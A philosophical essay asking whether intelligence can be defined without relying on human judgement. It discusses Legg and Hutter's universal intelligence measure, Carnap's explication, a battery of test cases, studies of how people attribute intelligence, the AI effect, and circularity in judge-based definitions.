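# Can intelligence be defined without relying on human judgement?

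## The dilemma and the concepts needed to state it

Intelligence is the property people have in mind when they call a colleague clever, rank a dog above a bacterium or ask whether a machine can think. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed dozens of definitions and agreed on none. They disagree partly about the role of human judgement. Some definitions make intelligence depend on how a thing seems to people, or on how it compares with them. Others treat it as a property like mass, which a thing has to some degree whatever anyone thinks, and which a suitable procedure could measure without asking for an opinion. The choice makes little difference when psychologists compare one person with another, but it matters for animals and machines. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) points out that people judge each other's intelligence from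 past dealings with other people. Neither that experience nor the standard tests for humans help much in judging a monkey or a new learning algorithm.

A small experiment illustrates the difficulty. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave the same test to twenty people from a university department (doctoral students, teachers and researchers) and to Q-learning, a simple, widely used learning program that keeps a table estimating the reward each action will bring in each situation. In the test, the player moves from cell to cell in small abstract worlds, collecting rewards and penalties. The test's design comes from the theory of computation, not from a panel of judges. On a scale from −1 to 1, the people averaged 0.237 and the program 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant.

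Someone who trusts the test should now rate Q-learning's intelligence more highly, while someone who is sure that Q-learning is less intelligent than a university lecturer should conclude that the test measures something else. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues drew the second conclusion. They remark that "we do not consider Q-learning very intelligent", and infer that the scores do not represent the real difference between the program and the people. They had other suspicions about the test, for instance that its worlds were too simple to allow rich interaction. But they had asked at the outset whether the scores would match the real difference in intelligence, and the experiment gave them no way to answer that except by relying on their prior opinion.

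### The argument in numbered form

Any definition that leaves out human judgement risks the same problem, which is one half of a dilemma. Two terms make the dilemma easier to state. The *commonsense ranking* is the order in which most people would place things by intelligence, for example bacterium, dog, child, adult. A definition makes a *misclassification* when it contradicts this ranking, for example by rating Q-learning as intelligent as a lecturer.

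1. A definition of intelligence either mentions human judgement or does not.
2. If it does, it makes intelligence relative to humans: had people judged differently, different things would have been intelligent.
3. If the judgement in question is about what is intelligent, the definition also uses the very notion that needs explaining, and so may be circular.
4. If a definition does not mention human judgement, it could still be wrong, so there must be something to check it against.
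5. The only check at hand is human judgement about particular cases, which is to say the commonsense ranking.
6. Definitions that leave human judgement out misclassify some cases.
7. So every definition is either relative to humans and possibly circular, or in conflict with the only check there is.

Premise 1 is a point of logic. Premises 3 to 6 can all be denied, and so can the assumption behind premise 2 that being relative to humans is a defect. Relative terms are often useful. Whether a mushroom is edible, for example, depends on which species eats it. As for premise 3, a definition can mention verdicts of "intelligent" without harm if one can collect the verdicts without already knowing what intelligence is, say by recording which button the judges press.

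Some people reject premise 4, that a definition needs checking at all, though it looks hard to deny. The blog essay *On the definition of intelligence* adopts a formula of Legg and Hutter's as what intelligence is, the way one adopts an axiom, and accepts the consequence that all animals are more intelligent than AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a very high level. A stipulation of this kind cannot be mistaken, but anyone else may stipulate something different, and the two people would then have nothing to argue about. The essay does not entirely treat its definition as a stipulation, however, since its stated reason for liking the formula is that it ranks humans and other animals above AlphaGo, which again relies on the commonsense ranking.

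The argument depends mostly on premise 5, which is too strong as it stands. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) defend a measure that averages an agent's success over all computable environments. They derive it step by step from experts' definitions, show that it puts some simple learning programs in a sensible order, and connect it to a mathematical theory of optimal learning agents. The mathematical connection doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about cases. They add that a machine with a high score would be powerful and useful whether or not we call the measured property intelligence. So there are checks other than the one premise 5 describes. But usefulness and mathematical connections can show only that the property is worth measuring. To show that it is *intelligence*, Legg and Hutter rely on the experts' definitions, which record human judgement about the concept, and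 on the simple programs, which come out in the order "we would intuitively expect". They also require that a definition not appeal to the opinions of human judges. This doesn't contradict their reliance on human judgement, because an opinion can guide the choice of a definition without appearing in it, but their measure is still subject to the check that premise 5 describes.

The commonsense ranking is also a less stable check than the numbered argument implies. Legg and Hutter recall that psychologists once considered feats of memory and arithmetic hallmarks of human intelligence, but that these tasks no longer seemed to test intelligence once machines could do them easily. If opinions about what requires intelligence change as machines improve, a definition that contradicts current opinion might match what people think later.

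That leaves premise 6, which generalises about the definitions people have tried and can be settled only by trying them. A misclassification in an experiment need not count against the definition being tested, because a practical test only approximates it. Legg and Hutter compare this to randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any significant regularity but can test in practice only with a finite list of checks for particular regularities. If someone built a perfectly regular sequence that passed every check, the right response would be to improve the list and keep the definition. A defender of an objective definition may say the same about the Q-learning result, or may accept the result and give up the opinion it contradicts. Legg and Hutter were partly open to this second response four years earlier, when they wondered whether humans, whose brains are specialised for human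 senses, would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms.

### The definitions on offer

Wolfram Science's *Defining intelligence* dates psychologists' attempts to define intelligence independently of education and culture to the beginning of the twentieth century. In 1904, Charles Spearman suggested that one general factor, usually called g, might be associated with all intellectual tasks. The intelligence quotient, or IQ, followed a few years later and is defined relative to people. A modern IQ score places someone within a larger group whose average is fixed at 100. Legg and Hutter argue that such a relative score is of little use for machines, because some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the comparison group changes with every advance in technology.

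The founders of artificial intelligence mostly stated openly that their standard was human. Darling's encyclopedia entry *artificial intelligence* credits John McCarthy, who coined the field's name in 1955, with the aim of making machines behave in "ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". Marvin Minsky's 1968 paraphrase describes machines doing things "that would require intelligence if done by man". Both wordings compare the machine to an imagined human, and McCarthy's also includes an imagined audience that would call the behaviour intelligent. Neither defines intelligence, since both use the word.

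Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They found that three features recurred. Intelligence belongs to an individual that interacts with an environment, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the individual can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these into their own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

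That sentence doesn't mention a judge, but some of the definitions behind it do. For the psychologist Howard Gardner, an intelligence is an ability to solve problems or make products "that are valued within one or more cultural settings". George Stoddard's list of the marks of intelligent activity includes "social value". The AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defined intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks "(to observers)" like an immense space of possibilities, so a different observer might give a different verdict. Legg and Hutter left these clauses out of their summary because they were looking for what the definitions share. They also grant that it is difficult to argue that any one definition is objectively the correct one. Their summary is therefore good evidence of what experts tend to agree on, but it doesn't establish whether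 the experts are right.

After half a century in the field, McCarthy was more doubtful. *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), a set of questions and answers for lay readers, defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". McCarthy then asks whether there is a solid definition that does not depend on relating intelligence to human intelligence, and answers "Not yet." McCarthy explains that nobody can yet say in general which computations "we want to call intelligent", because researchers understand only some of the mechanisms involved.

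This is an admission of ignorance, and it leaves room for an objective definition once the mechanisms are known. Yet the phrase "want to call" suggests that even the finished definition would have to fit what people are prepared to call intelligent. McCarthy seems not to have minded the lack of a definition very much. His earlier note *Defining intelligence* describes the exercise as "not very fruitful" for AI, which has to identify separate mechanisms, such as tree search, pattern matching, learning from experience and logical inference, and analyse each by itself.

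### Three different complaints

Critics of a definition of intelligence tend to conflate three complaints: that it depends on humans, that it is circular, and that it misclassifies things. A definition can have any one of these problems without the others.

IQ depends on humans because the score compares a person with other people, but the calculation is not circular, since it needs only the person's answers and the comparison group's scores. "Intelligence is the ability to behave intelligently" is circular, although it doesn't mention humans. Its circularity is *vicious*, meaning that the definition uses the term being defined in a way that stops it from explaining or deciding anything. Nobody could use it to find out whether an octopus is intelligent. Several definitions in the 2007 collection come close to this by using a near-synonym. One is just "cognitive ability". Another, from the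 psychologist Lewis Terman, is "The ability to carry on abstract thinking", which Legg and Hutter complain merely shifts the problem to defining abstract thinking.

A measure of intelligence can misclassify organisms without being circular or depending on human opinion. An example is the number of surviving offspring an organism has. A biologist can count them without consulting anyone's views on intelligence, but by this standard, as Legg and Hutter observe, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

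*Playing Taboo with Intelligence* gives a subtler case, in which the essay's author imagines receiving ten billion dollars from Bill Gates. The money would greatly increase the author's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments", the phrase in Legg and Hutter's summary. But the essay argues that people probably would not say the author had become more intelligent, so it divides the ability by the resources used. The revised definition still mentions no human judge, but it was revised to fit what people would say.

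A definition that avoids one of these complaints tends to be open to another. Call a definition *judge-based* if it defines being intelligent as getting a certain verdict from a human judge. The best-known candidates descend from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine can pass for human in typed conversation. If the judges are typical and know the facts, a judge-based definition can hardly misclassify, because its verdicts and the commonsense ranking both come from human judgement. That reliance on human judgement also leaves it open to the other two complaints. Defining intelligence by number of offspring avoids those two but misclassifies badly. So showing that a definition is not viciously circular does not show that it would suit a creature very unlike a human, and independence from human opinion is no evidence that a definition classifies cases correctly.

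In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote, "Intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests." All three complaints apply to this definition. Humans write the tests, and the definition contains the word it is meant to define. Legg and Hutter also point out that a program made only of special routines for number sequences, verbal analogies and shape puzzles could earn a respectable score while being almost useless at anything else. Listing the tests by name and deleting the word "intelligence" would remove the circularity, but the other two complaints would still apply.

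### Agents, rewards and complexity

A definition of intelligence that doesn't rely on human judgement needs terms that don't rely on it either. Most attempts take their terms from the theory of computation and from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward.

Legg and Hutter introduce the first group of terms with a game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle, a player guesses how many will land heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. Then the game repeats. The *agent* is whatever acts, here the player, and the *environment* is what it acts on, here the coins and the payout rules. In each round the agent chooses an action (its guess), then receives an observation (how the coins fell) and a *reward*, a number that scores how well it did (1 dollar or 0).

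The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions given everything that has happened so far. A policy π gives a probability π(a | h) to each action a after each history h of past observations, rewards and actions. The environment is a similar rule that gives a probability to each observation and reward after each history and action. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the policy "always guess 1" earns 50 cents a round on average, and guessing at random earns about 33 cents. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, "always guess 1" wins only 18% of rounds and "always guess 2" wins 81%. A policy that counts the heads and changes its guess accordingly will do well with either pair of coins. The definitions in the 2007 collection all involve this sort of adaptability.

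This vocabulary does not describe what goes on inside the agent, so two agents that always choose alike are mathematically the same agent, whatever their internal workings. It also leaves open how to add up rewards over time. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, and another that spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds, the first agent has a total of 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer draws level at round 640 and stays ahead from then on. Which agent did better therefore depends on when one stops counting, and the rewards alone do not determine when that should be.

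A measure that covers many environments also has to decide how much each one counts. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, and for that they need a measure of simplicity that is not somebody's impression. They use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object:

K(x) = the smallest length(p), over all programs p such that U(p) = x.

A string of a trillion zeros is very long but has low complexity, because a short program can print "0" a trillion times. A string of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Environments have complexities too, since a program can describe an environment's rules. The coin game needs only a short program.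 No general method finds the shortest program for an arbitrary object, so in practice complexity has to be approximated.

The U in the formula is a *universal Turing machine*. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal one can imitate any other Turing machine if given the right program. U is the reference machine, which means that complexity is measured relative to it, and there are infinitely many universal machines to choose from. Usually the choice matters little. If a program q lets a second machine imitate the first, then any object's complexity on the second machine exceeds its complexity on the first by at most the length of q.

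But q can be long. For example, a machine could print one particular random million-bit string when given the one-bit program "1", and handle any program beginning with "0" by dropping the 0 and running the rest as U would. This machine is universal, and every other object's complexity is at most one bit higher on it than on U, but the random string's complexity falls from about a million bits to one. Legg and Hutter say such differences will be small for "reasonable" machines. They concede that the choice of machine can still change the order in which their measure ranks agents, and that nobody had yet found an elegant way to single out one machine as the right one.

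## Choosing what a definition must do and which cases test it

Testing definitions of intelligence requires a standard of success. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang first distinguishes dictionary definitions from working definitions. A dictionary definition describes how people currently use a term, which a survey can establish. A working definition prescribes a use, usually one that a researcher or team proposes to guide their own work. The dictionary definition of "artificial intelligence" is roughly whatever AI researchers have been doing. Journal reviewers can use that definition to decide whether a submission is in scope, but it doesn't help someone build an intelligent machine, because AI researchers have been pursuing incompatible aims.

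Dictionary definitions report common usage, so one that departs from it is mistaken. A working definition can depart from usage on purpose, and we then have to judge whether the departure was worthwhile.

### Carnap's four requirements

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same problem with probability in 1950. He wanted to replace the vague everyday concept with an exact one close enough to be used in its place, a procedure he called *explication*. Before proposing a replacement, he listed four requirements for it: similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Wang applies these requirements to intelligence.

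Similarity to ordinary usage constrains a definition in several ways. Intelligence was first attributed to people, so a definition that excluded normal adults would be about something else. But people also talk meaningfully about intelligence in animals, groups and extraterrestrials, so the definition can't rest on biological, historical or social properties that only humans have. It also can't be so broad that everything qualifies, since most people would deny that an ordinary sorting or arithmetic program is intelligent. Some usage can be ignored, such as marketing that calls a product "intelligent" when it is merely better or more powerful.

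An exact definition of intelligence can't use "mind", "thinking", "wisdom" or "consciousness" unless those words are defined first, which is no easier than defining intelligence. Because intelligence comes in degrees, an exact definition should also include a way to determine the degree. Wang prefers formal definitions for this reason, but warns that a formula still needs interpreting. For example, the axioms of probability fully fix its mathematical meaning, but people still dispute how to apply it.

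Wang considers a definition fruitful if it gives AI research a clear goal and specifies which features of the human mind designers should reproduce and which they should leave out. Simplicity matters because a simpler concept is easier to use.

Two of the definitions from the previous section each meet some of the requirements but fail others. The number of surviving offspring is exact and simple, and biologists find it very fruitful, but it is not at all similar to what people mean by intelligence. "Cognitive ability" is very similar to what people mean, but it is not exact.

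Most serious candidates meet all four requirements moderately well, so someone has to weigh the requirements against each other. Wang describes the final choice as a weighted sum and acknowledges that researchers set the weights subjectively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes Carnap's own view slightly differently, with simplicity only breaking ties between explications that already meet the other requirements. On either account, human judgement affects which definition is chosen, even if that definition never mentions a human. Wang doesn't conclude that all definitions are equally good. Two researchers with different weights can still agree that one definition is more exact than another.

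### A list that excludes opinion

In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) drew up a longer list of requirements to compare eleven proposed tests and definitions. Much of it restates Carnap's requirements in engineering terms. A test should be formal, fully specified, quick to run and informative, giving one or more numbers instead of pass or fail. It should apply to anything from a fly to a learning algorithm, and cover the range from very low intelligence to far above human. It should measure learning over time, favour no culture or species, and not need rewriting whenever technology advances. The two requirements that matter most for the dilemma are that a test be *valid*, capturing intelligence and not some related quantity, and *objective*, making no appeal to subjective assessments such as the opinions of human judges.

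Some researchers want an objective definition of intelligence because the results of tests without one can depend on the judges. This happens when people try to tell machines from humans in typed conversation. One judge mistook a human participant for a machine because the judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

Removing the judges does not remove the dependence on humans, though. Legg and Hutter discuss Matthew Mahoney's proposal to test machines by how well they compress English text. Compressing text well requires predicting it well, because a program that can guess the next letter needs fewer bits to record it. In 2007 the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character, while people, who can draw on their knowledge of the world, needed about 1. The test uses no judge, but humans wrote the text, so a brilliant creature that had never met English would do badly.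 In another proposal, by W. D. Smith, an algorithm generates problems and scores the answers, but researchers devise the problem generators and add them to a common pool. Legg and Hutter complain that this leaves open what the tests should be. The scores also depend on the researchers' opinions about which problems call for intelligence.

It is hard to make a definition of intelligence both valid and objective, because the main check on validity is whether it matches people's existing opinions about which things are intelligent. Legg and Hutter use this check on other tests as well as their own. For example, they credit an earlier test made of sequence puzzles with "intuitively reasonable results" on humans.

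Consulting opinion in this way is harmless as long as the results match it. When they don't, someone may change the definition, and some changes make it depend on humans. This could happen to Legg and Hutter's own measure, which gives an environment μ more weight the lower its Kolmogorov complexity K(μ). Few of the simplest environments have anything to do with the world people live in, so human knowledge counts for little. Legg and Hutter suggest that anyone who wants the measure to reflect world knowledge can replace K(μ) with K(μ|D), the length of the shortest program that produces μ when given background data D, which doesn't count towards that length. If D is Wikipedia, as they suggest, an environment based on chess or English conversation needs a much shorter program and gets more weight. Scores would probably move closer to what people expect, but they would also depend on an encyclopedia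 that humans wrote about things that interest them.

Other repairs rely less on human opinion. For example, *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* deals with a sudden gift of money by dividing an agent's achievements by the resources it used, which adds nothing specifically human to the definition. So closeness to ordinary use is compatible with independence from human opinion. Whether a definition can have enough of both depends on whether repairs like this one are sufficient, which we can find out only by going through cases.

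### The test battery

Someone who picks the cases after seeing the definition can make almost any definition look good or bad. A fixed list, or *test battery*, avoids this. Most of the twelve cases below were chosen because they separate two things that usually go together. The middle column is an estimate of what most people would say.

| Case | Likely verdict of most people | What the case tests |
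|---|---|---|
| River | No intelligence | Whether reliably reaching an end point is enough |
| Thermostat | None, or next to none | Whether correcting departures from a target is enough |
| Bacterium | Very little | The bottom of the scale for living things |
| Natural selection | Not intelligent, though its products look designed | Whether impressive results are enough when nobody planned them |
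| Lookup-table machine | Not intelligent, despite its sensible replies | Whether good behaviour is enough, however it comes about |
| Basic reinforcement-learning program | Far below a dog | Whether success in very simple settings counts for too much |
| Chess program | Clever at one thing, and below a dog overall | Whether the definition requires breadth |
| Dog | Above a bacterium, below a child | The middle of the scale |
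| Five-year-old | Above a dog, below an adult | Whether the capacity to learn counts as well as present skill |
| Adult | At or near the top | Whether the definition is about intelligence at all |
| The same adult, given ten billion dollars | No change | Whether the definition separates ability from resources |
| Current language model | No settled verdict | Whether the definition can decide an open case and give a reason |

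A definition of intelligence in terms of goals has to make clear whether the river or the thermostat has a goal. A river flows around obstacles to the sea, but nothing in it registers whether it is getting closer. A thermostat, by contrast, measures the temperature of the room and acts on the difference from its setting, so it can compensate for an open window.

The lookup-table machine is an imaginary machine that stores a sensible reply to everything anyone might say to it and answers by retrieving that reply, without working anything out. Legg and Hutter credit the philosophers Ned Block and John Searle with the objection that a machine could appear intelligent in this way without being so. The table would be far too large to exist in practice, but it is logically possible. The machine behaves like an intelligent speaker but works differently, so it is a problem for every definition based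 only on behaviour and, as Legg and Hutter point out, for most intelligence tests. The adult with ten billion dollars is the reverse case, because the mind stays the same while the person can bring about much more.

The five-year-old is a harder test case than it looks. A cheap computer beats a five-year-old at chess and arithmetic, but few people would conclude that the computer is more intelligent. Some would also hesitate to call the child less intelligent than an adult, because they think the child merely knows less. The ranking of dog, child and adult is therefore firmest when it concerns what each can do and understand now.

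The last row covers language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. People disagree about how intelligent current ones are, so, unlike with the other rows, we cannot reject a definition because its verdict on them contradicts common opinion.

### How people judge intelligence

Everything in the middle column depends on a human ability that psychologists can study like any other. Kryven studies it in a doctoral thesis, *Attributed Intelligence*, on the grounds that humans will judge whether artificial intelligence has succeeded.

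Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Outcome or Strategy?*, showed people short animated films of a mouse looking for a treat in a maze. The mouse knows the layout but not where the treat is, and it can't see through walls. How quickly it finds the treat therefore depends on luck as well as skill. A sensible mouse searches the rooms in an order that keeps the expected journey short, but it may still find the treat in the last room, while a careless mouse may run straight into it.

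A planning program generated the films. At each step it gave every available move a value Q, based on how likely the treat was to lie in that direction and how far away, and then chose move a with probability

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ), summing over all available moves b.

τ controls how erratic the mouse is. As τ approaches 0, the mouse always takes the best move, and as τ becomes very large, it moves at random. Kryven and colleagues used either 0 or 0.01. At 0.01, a mouse choosing between two moves whose values differ by 0.01 picks the better one 73% of the time, and if the values differ by 0.1, it almost never picks the worse one. So a "noisy" mouse makes mistakes mainly when two moves are almost equally good. The researchers could also make a mouse forget where it had looked, or give it correct advance knowledge of where the treat was likely to be, which looks like luck to a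 viewer.

In the first experiment, twelve people at the University of Waterloo watched 30 films and rated each mouse from 1 (less intelligent) to 5 (more intelligent). Mice that planned optimally averaged 4.7 when they found the treat early and 4.6 when they found it late, so luck made no detectable difference. Noisy mice averaged 4.1, mice with advance knowledge 3.9, and noisy mice that also forgot 3.0. A very forgetful mouse that wandered got 1.6. Planning quality accounted for about 54% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 32% for the number of moves and return visits to the same cells.

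The second experiment gave a less tidy result. Thirty people recruited online rated 40 films, about half of which stopped before the mouse found the treat. On average they rated the optimal mouse higher when it was lucky, 4.5 against 4.1, but they fell into two groups. Nineteen judged by strategy and rated the optimal mouse about the same whether it was lucky or unlucky, 4.3 and 4.5. The other eleven judged by outcome and gave it 4.9 when it was lucky and 3.3 when it was unlucky. They also gave 4.9 to the mouse with advance knowledge. When the film stopped early, the outcome group rated good and bad decisions alike, while the strategy group still rated good ones higher. Both groups rated the aimless mouse lowest, at 1.1 and 1.3.

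Kryven, Ullman and colleagues ran a larger study in 2021, *Plans or Outcomes*, with three experiments using the same kind of task. In the version that people play themselves, described in *Approximate planning in spatial search*, every hidden tile is equally likely to conceal the exit, and the player tries to reach it in as few steps as possible. The 2021 study measured outcome by how well the agent had done by the time it reached the goal, and planning by how close its moves came to those of an ideal planner. Judges used both, and still credited good planning when the outcome was hidden. The weight they gave to each correlated with their capacity for cognitive reflection, roughly the readiness to check a quick answer before accepting it. Kryven and colleagues suggest that people judge by plans when they have enough context and mental resources, and fall back on outcomes when they don't.

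These findings give some support to the commonsense ranking. A fairly simple model of good planning predicts much of how people rate intelligence, and the judges agreed about the worst case even though they disagreed about luck. The strategy judges' ratings are also close to what an objective definition based on expected reward would measure, because expected reward is an average over everything that might have happened, and a single stroke of luck hardly affects it.

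But the same findings show that "what most people would say" can hide two different standards. Someone who judges by outcomes might well rate the adult higher once they have ten billion dollars, because the money will bring better results. The mouse with advance knowledge resembles the lookup-table machine, because both have the answer without working it out. The Waterloo judges rated the mouse 0.8 points below the optimal planner, but the outcome group gave it nearly the top score. For the adult and the lookup-table machine, the table's expected verdict is probably that of a majority, and of the more reflective people within it.

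The experiments also don't test most of the ranking. Every judge compared one mouse with another in a simple maze where the goal was known. No judge had to compare a mouse with a thermostat or a chess program. The samples in 2016 were also small.

Studies of AI products come closer to the last row of the table. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) reports how users of a plain-text translation tool rated it in several respects. Their ratings of output quality were strongly associated with their ratings of the tool's intelligence (a standardised coefficient of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the two rise exactly together). Perceived intelligence was also associated, at 0.65, with the belief that the tool understands, anticipates and plans. The tool had no face and made no small talk, so those cues can't explain the result. However, users gave all the ratings at about the same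 time, so the study can't show which belief led to which.

*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), a study of an AI assistant built into an online platform, distinguishes the belief that an assistant is knowledgeable and capable from the belief that it has motives and intentions, as a person does. It also reports that earlier studies of several kinds of assistant found that the two beliefs went together. If people find it hard to separate them, part of what looks like a judgement about a language model's intelligence may be a reaction to how much it resembles a person. A definition that ignored the resemblance would then conflict with common opinion without being wrong about intelligence.

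### The AI effect

The verdicts also change over time. The *AI effect* is the habit of no longer counting a feat as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (November 2025) gives two examples. People had long treated chess as a stand-in for thinking, but it mattered much less to discussions of intelligence after IBM's program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 2025, OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 decisively passed the Turing test, for decades the main benchmark of machine intelligence, and the result drew little attention. The article cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever machines gain an ability that had seemed uniquely human, in order to keep humans distinct.

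The article describes a thought experiment from its author's friend, who suggested that if today's systems were taken back to 1995, most people would call their intelligence at least humanlike. If that is right, people relying on common sense in 1995 and 2025 would rank the same machine differently.

How much this damages the ranking depends on whether people changed what they mean by intelligence or learned something about chess. Hofstadter suspects that they changed the meaning to keep machines out. But they may have kept the meaning and learned that chess was weaker evidence of intelligence than they had thought. Strong human players can usually do many other things that take thought, so chess was reasonable evidence of a more general ability. Deep Blue played better than anyone and could do little else. Someone who stopped treating chess as a mark of intelligence for that reason was right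 to do so. Legg and Hutter's objection to IQ tests for machines rests on the same reasoning.

The second explanation works well for chess and arithmetic, but less well for the Turing test. That test appealed to people mainly because conversation can cover any subject, so a narrow trick should not be enough to pass. Someone who dismisses the result should still name a missing ability that others can check, such as learning a new job over several months, rather than rule the machine out because it is a machine.

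The published evidence for the AI effect consists mostly of anecdotes like these. Thin press coverage is a poor measure of what people believe, since newspapers also ignore things that everyone has come to expect. The translation study from August 2026 is weak evidence against the effect, because users who rated the tool's work more highly also thought the tool was more intelligent. They evidently didn't discount good work just because a machine had done it. But the study was a single survey of one product, and the AI effect is a claim about how people's judgements change. To test it properly, researchers would have to ask comparable people the same questions about the same feats over many years.

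Changing standards can also affect contracts. Under the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, an independent panel of experts must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), and some of Microsoft's rights depend on the outcome. Scientific American asks how the panel will decide. If the panel members' idea of intelligence shifts with each new model, its decision could depend on when OpenAI makes the claim.

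So some parts of the ranking deserve more trust than others. The judgements that a dog is more intelligent than a bacterium, and an adult human more intelligent than a dog, are about as secure as any opinion on the subject. People have already moved the chess program once, for what seems a good reason. A little argument might also change opinions about natural selection and the lookup-table machine, because most people have never considered these cases.

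### Counterexample or discovery

A definition can contradict one of the secure verdicts without being wrong. Carnap's example was the word "fish". The everyday concept originally applied to whales, but reclassifying them as non-fish proved useful for biological research, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. People had been quite sure that whales were fish, and an explication may overrule even such verdicts if it is fruitful enough. By fruitfulness Carnap meant usefulness in theory, such as allowing people to state general laws or to connect the concept with established theories.

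The narrower concept of fish was fruitful because whales differ from trout in many ways besides the one that first leads someone to separate them. Whales breathe air, keep a constant body temperature and suckle their young. A zoologist told that an animal is a fish in the narrow sense can therefore infer far more about it than one told only that it has fins and lives in the sea. It is also easy to explain why people used to classify whales as fish, since whales look like fish from a boat.

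This suggests that when a definition of intelligence contradicts a secure verdict, the conflict should count as a *discovery* if the new classification leads to further truths about the case that nobody built into the definition. Otherwise it should count as a *counterexample*.

If we measure intelligence by number of offspring, bacteria are the most intelligent creatures on earth. If this were a discovery, it would give us reason to expect something else of bacteria, perhaps that they learn quickly or solve unfamiliar problems well. It doesn't, so it is a counterexample to the definition. The adult with ten billion dollars is also a counterexample. Saying that the money has raised this person's intelligence lets us predict larger purchases, which everyone expected anyway, but gives us no reason to predict faster learning or fewer mistakes in a maze. When Q-learning scored level with university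 staff, the result did suggest that the program would keep up with them on other tasks. If it can't, the equal score reflected only the small worlds used in the test. The demotion of chess does count as a discovery, because anyone who concluded in 1997 that skill at chess can exist without general ability would have been right to expect more programs that were superb at one game and poor at everything else.

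Discoveries that overturn ordinary classifications also have to be few. The narrower concept of fish excluded whales but kept trout and herring. If it had excluded trout as well, people would have said that the biologists were studying something else. Wang's remark about the normal adult sets the same limit for intelligence. A definition under which ordinary adults have no intelligence could not be justified, however useful it was to theory.

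The rule still relies on human judgement, because people decide which further truths are worth having, just as they set the weights in Wang's sum. But an observer can check whether a program learns a second task, or a bacterium solves a new problem, without asking anyone whether it is intelligent. The rule also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the definition. A strange verdict should count against the definition until some of the predictions come true, since anyone can say that the verdict will prove useful one day.

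## Checking a definition that names a judge for circularity

One line is enough to state a judge-based definition:

(J) x is intelligent if and only if suitable humans, in suitable conditions, would judge that x is intelligent.

Judge-based definitions rarely misclassify, so the serious objection to (J) is that it is circular. People who make this objection may mean any of three things. The first is that the judgement itself uses the word "intelligent". The second is that the judges presumably have to be intelligent to be suitable. The third is that the judges may be measuring everything else against human beings, whose own intelligence (J) leaves unexplained.

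### Substituting the definition into itself

Suppose (J) gives the meaning of "intelligent". Then we may replace the word wherever it occurs, including inside (J) itself. One replacement gives:

x is intelligent if and only if suitable humans would judge that suitable humans would judge that x is intelligent.

After n replacements, the sentence has n + 1 layers of judging and still ends in the word "intelligent", so someone who doesn't know what that word means never learns what the judges are supposed to be judging. The judges have the same problem, because if (J) gives the meaning, then to judge a dog intelligent is to judge what other people would judge about what other people would judge, and so on.

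Philosophers have had the same dispute about colour. Pettit (2003), in *Looks as Powers*, reports that many of them think we can know *a priori* (without investigation) that red things are exactly the things disposed to look red to a normal observer under normal conditions. Boghossian and Velleman (1989), in *Colour as a Secondary Quality*, attack the view that this is also what we see, so that seeing a cherry as red means seeing it as disposed to look red. On that view, to see the cherry as disposed to look red and not blue, the viewer must see it as disposed to look disposed to look red, and so on without end, so the viewer never sees it as having any particular colour.

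Two of Boghossian and Velleman's opponents, John McDowell and David Wiggins, had accepted that the account was circular but denied that this did any harm. As Boghossian and Velleman present the defence, a circular account can be both true and informative. "Courage is a disposition to act courageously" won't teach anyone the word, but it tells us that courage is a disposition to behave in some way. Boghossian and Velleman grant this, but compare two descriptions of a man called Sam. "Sam is the father of Sam's children" doesn't identify him, but it tells us that he has children. "Sam is the father of Sam's father" would make him his own grandfather, which is impossible. They think the account of red is like the second description, because the content of the experience would have to contain itself as a part.

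In *Are Colors Secondary Qualities?*, Byrne and Hilbert reply that the regress depends on an illegitimate substitution. A person can believe that a glass contains water without believing that it contains H₂O, although water is H₂O. Similarly, someone can see a fire engine as red without seeing it as disposed to look red, even if those are the same property. If we instead read the sentences as being only about which property the person sees, however they think of it, the substitutions are legitimate. But then every line in the series requires the viewer to do the same thing, see red, and people do that easily.

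Byrne and Hilbert also point out that a circular claim about what a property is needn't be trivial. "Being square is the disposition to look square" is circular, but it isn't trivial, since most philosophers think it is false. They concede, though, that such a claim can't serve as a synonym or explain the property to someone who has no idea what it is.

(J) likewise leads to the regress as an account of what "intelligent" means, but not as a claim about which things are intelligent, because a judge can think that a dog is intelligent without thinking about other judges. So (J) could determine which things the concept applies to without explaining what it means.

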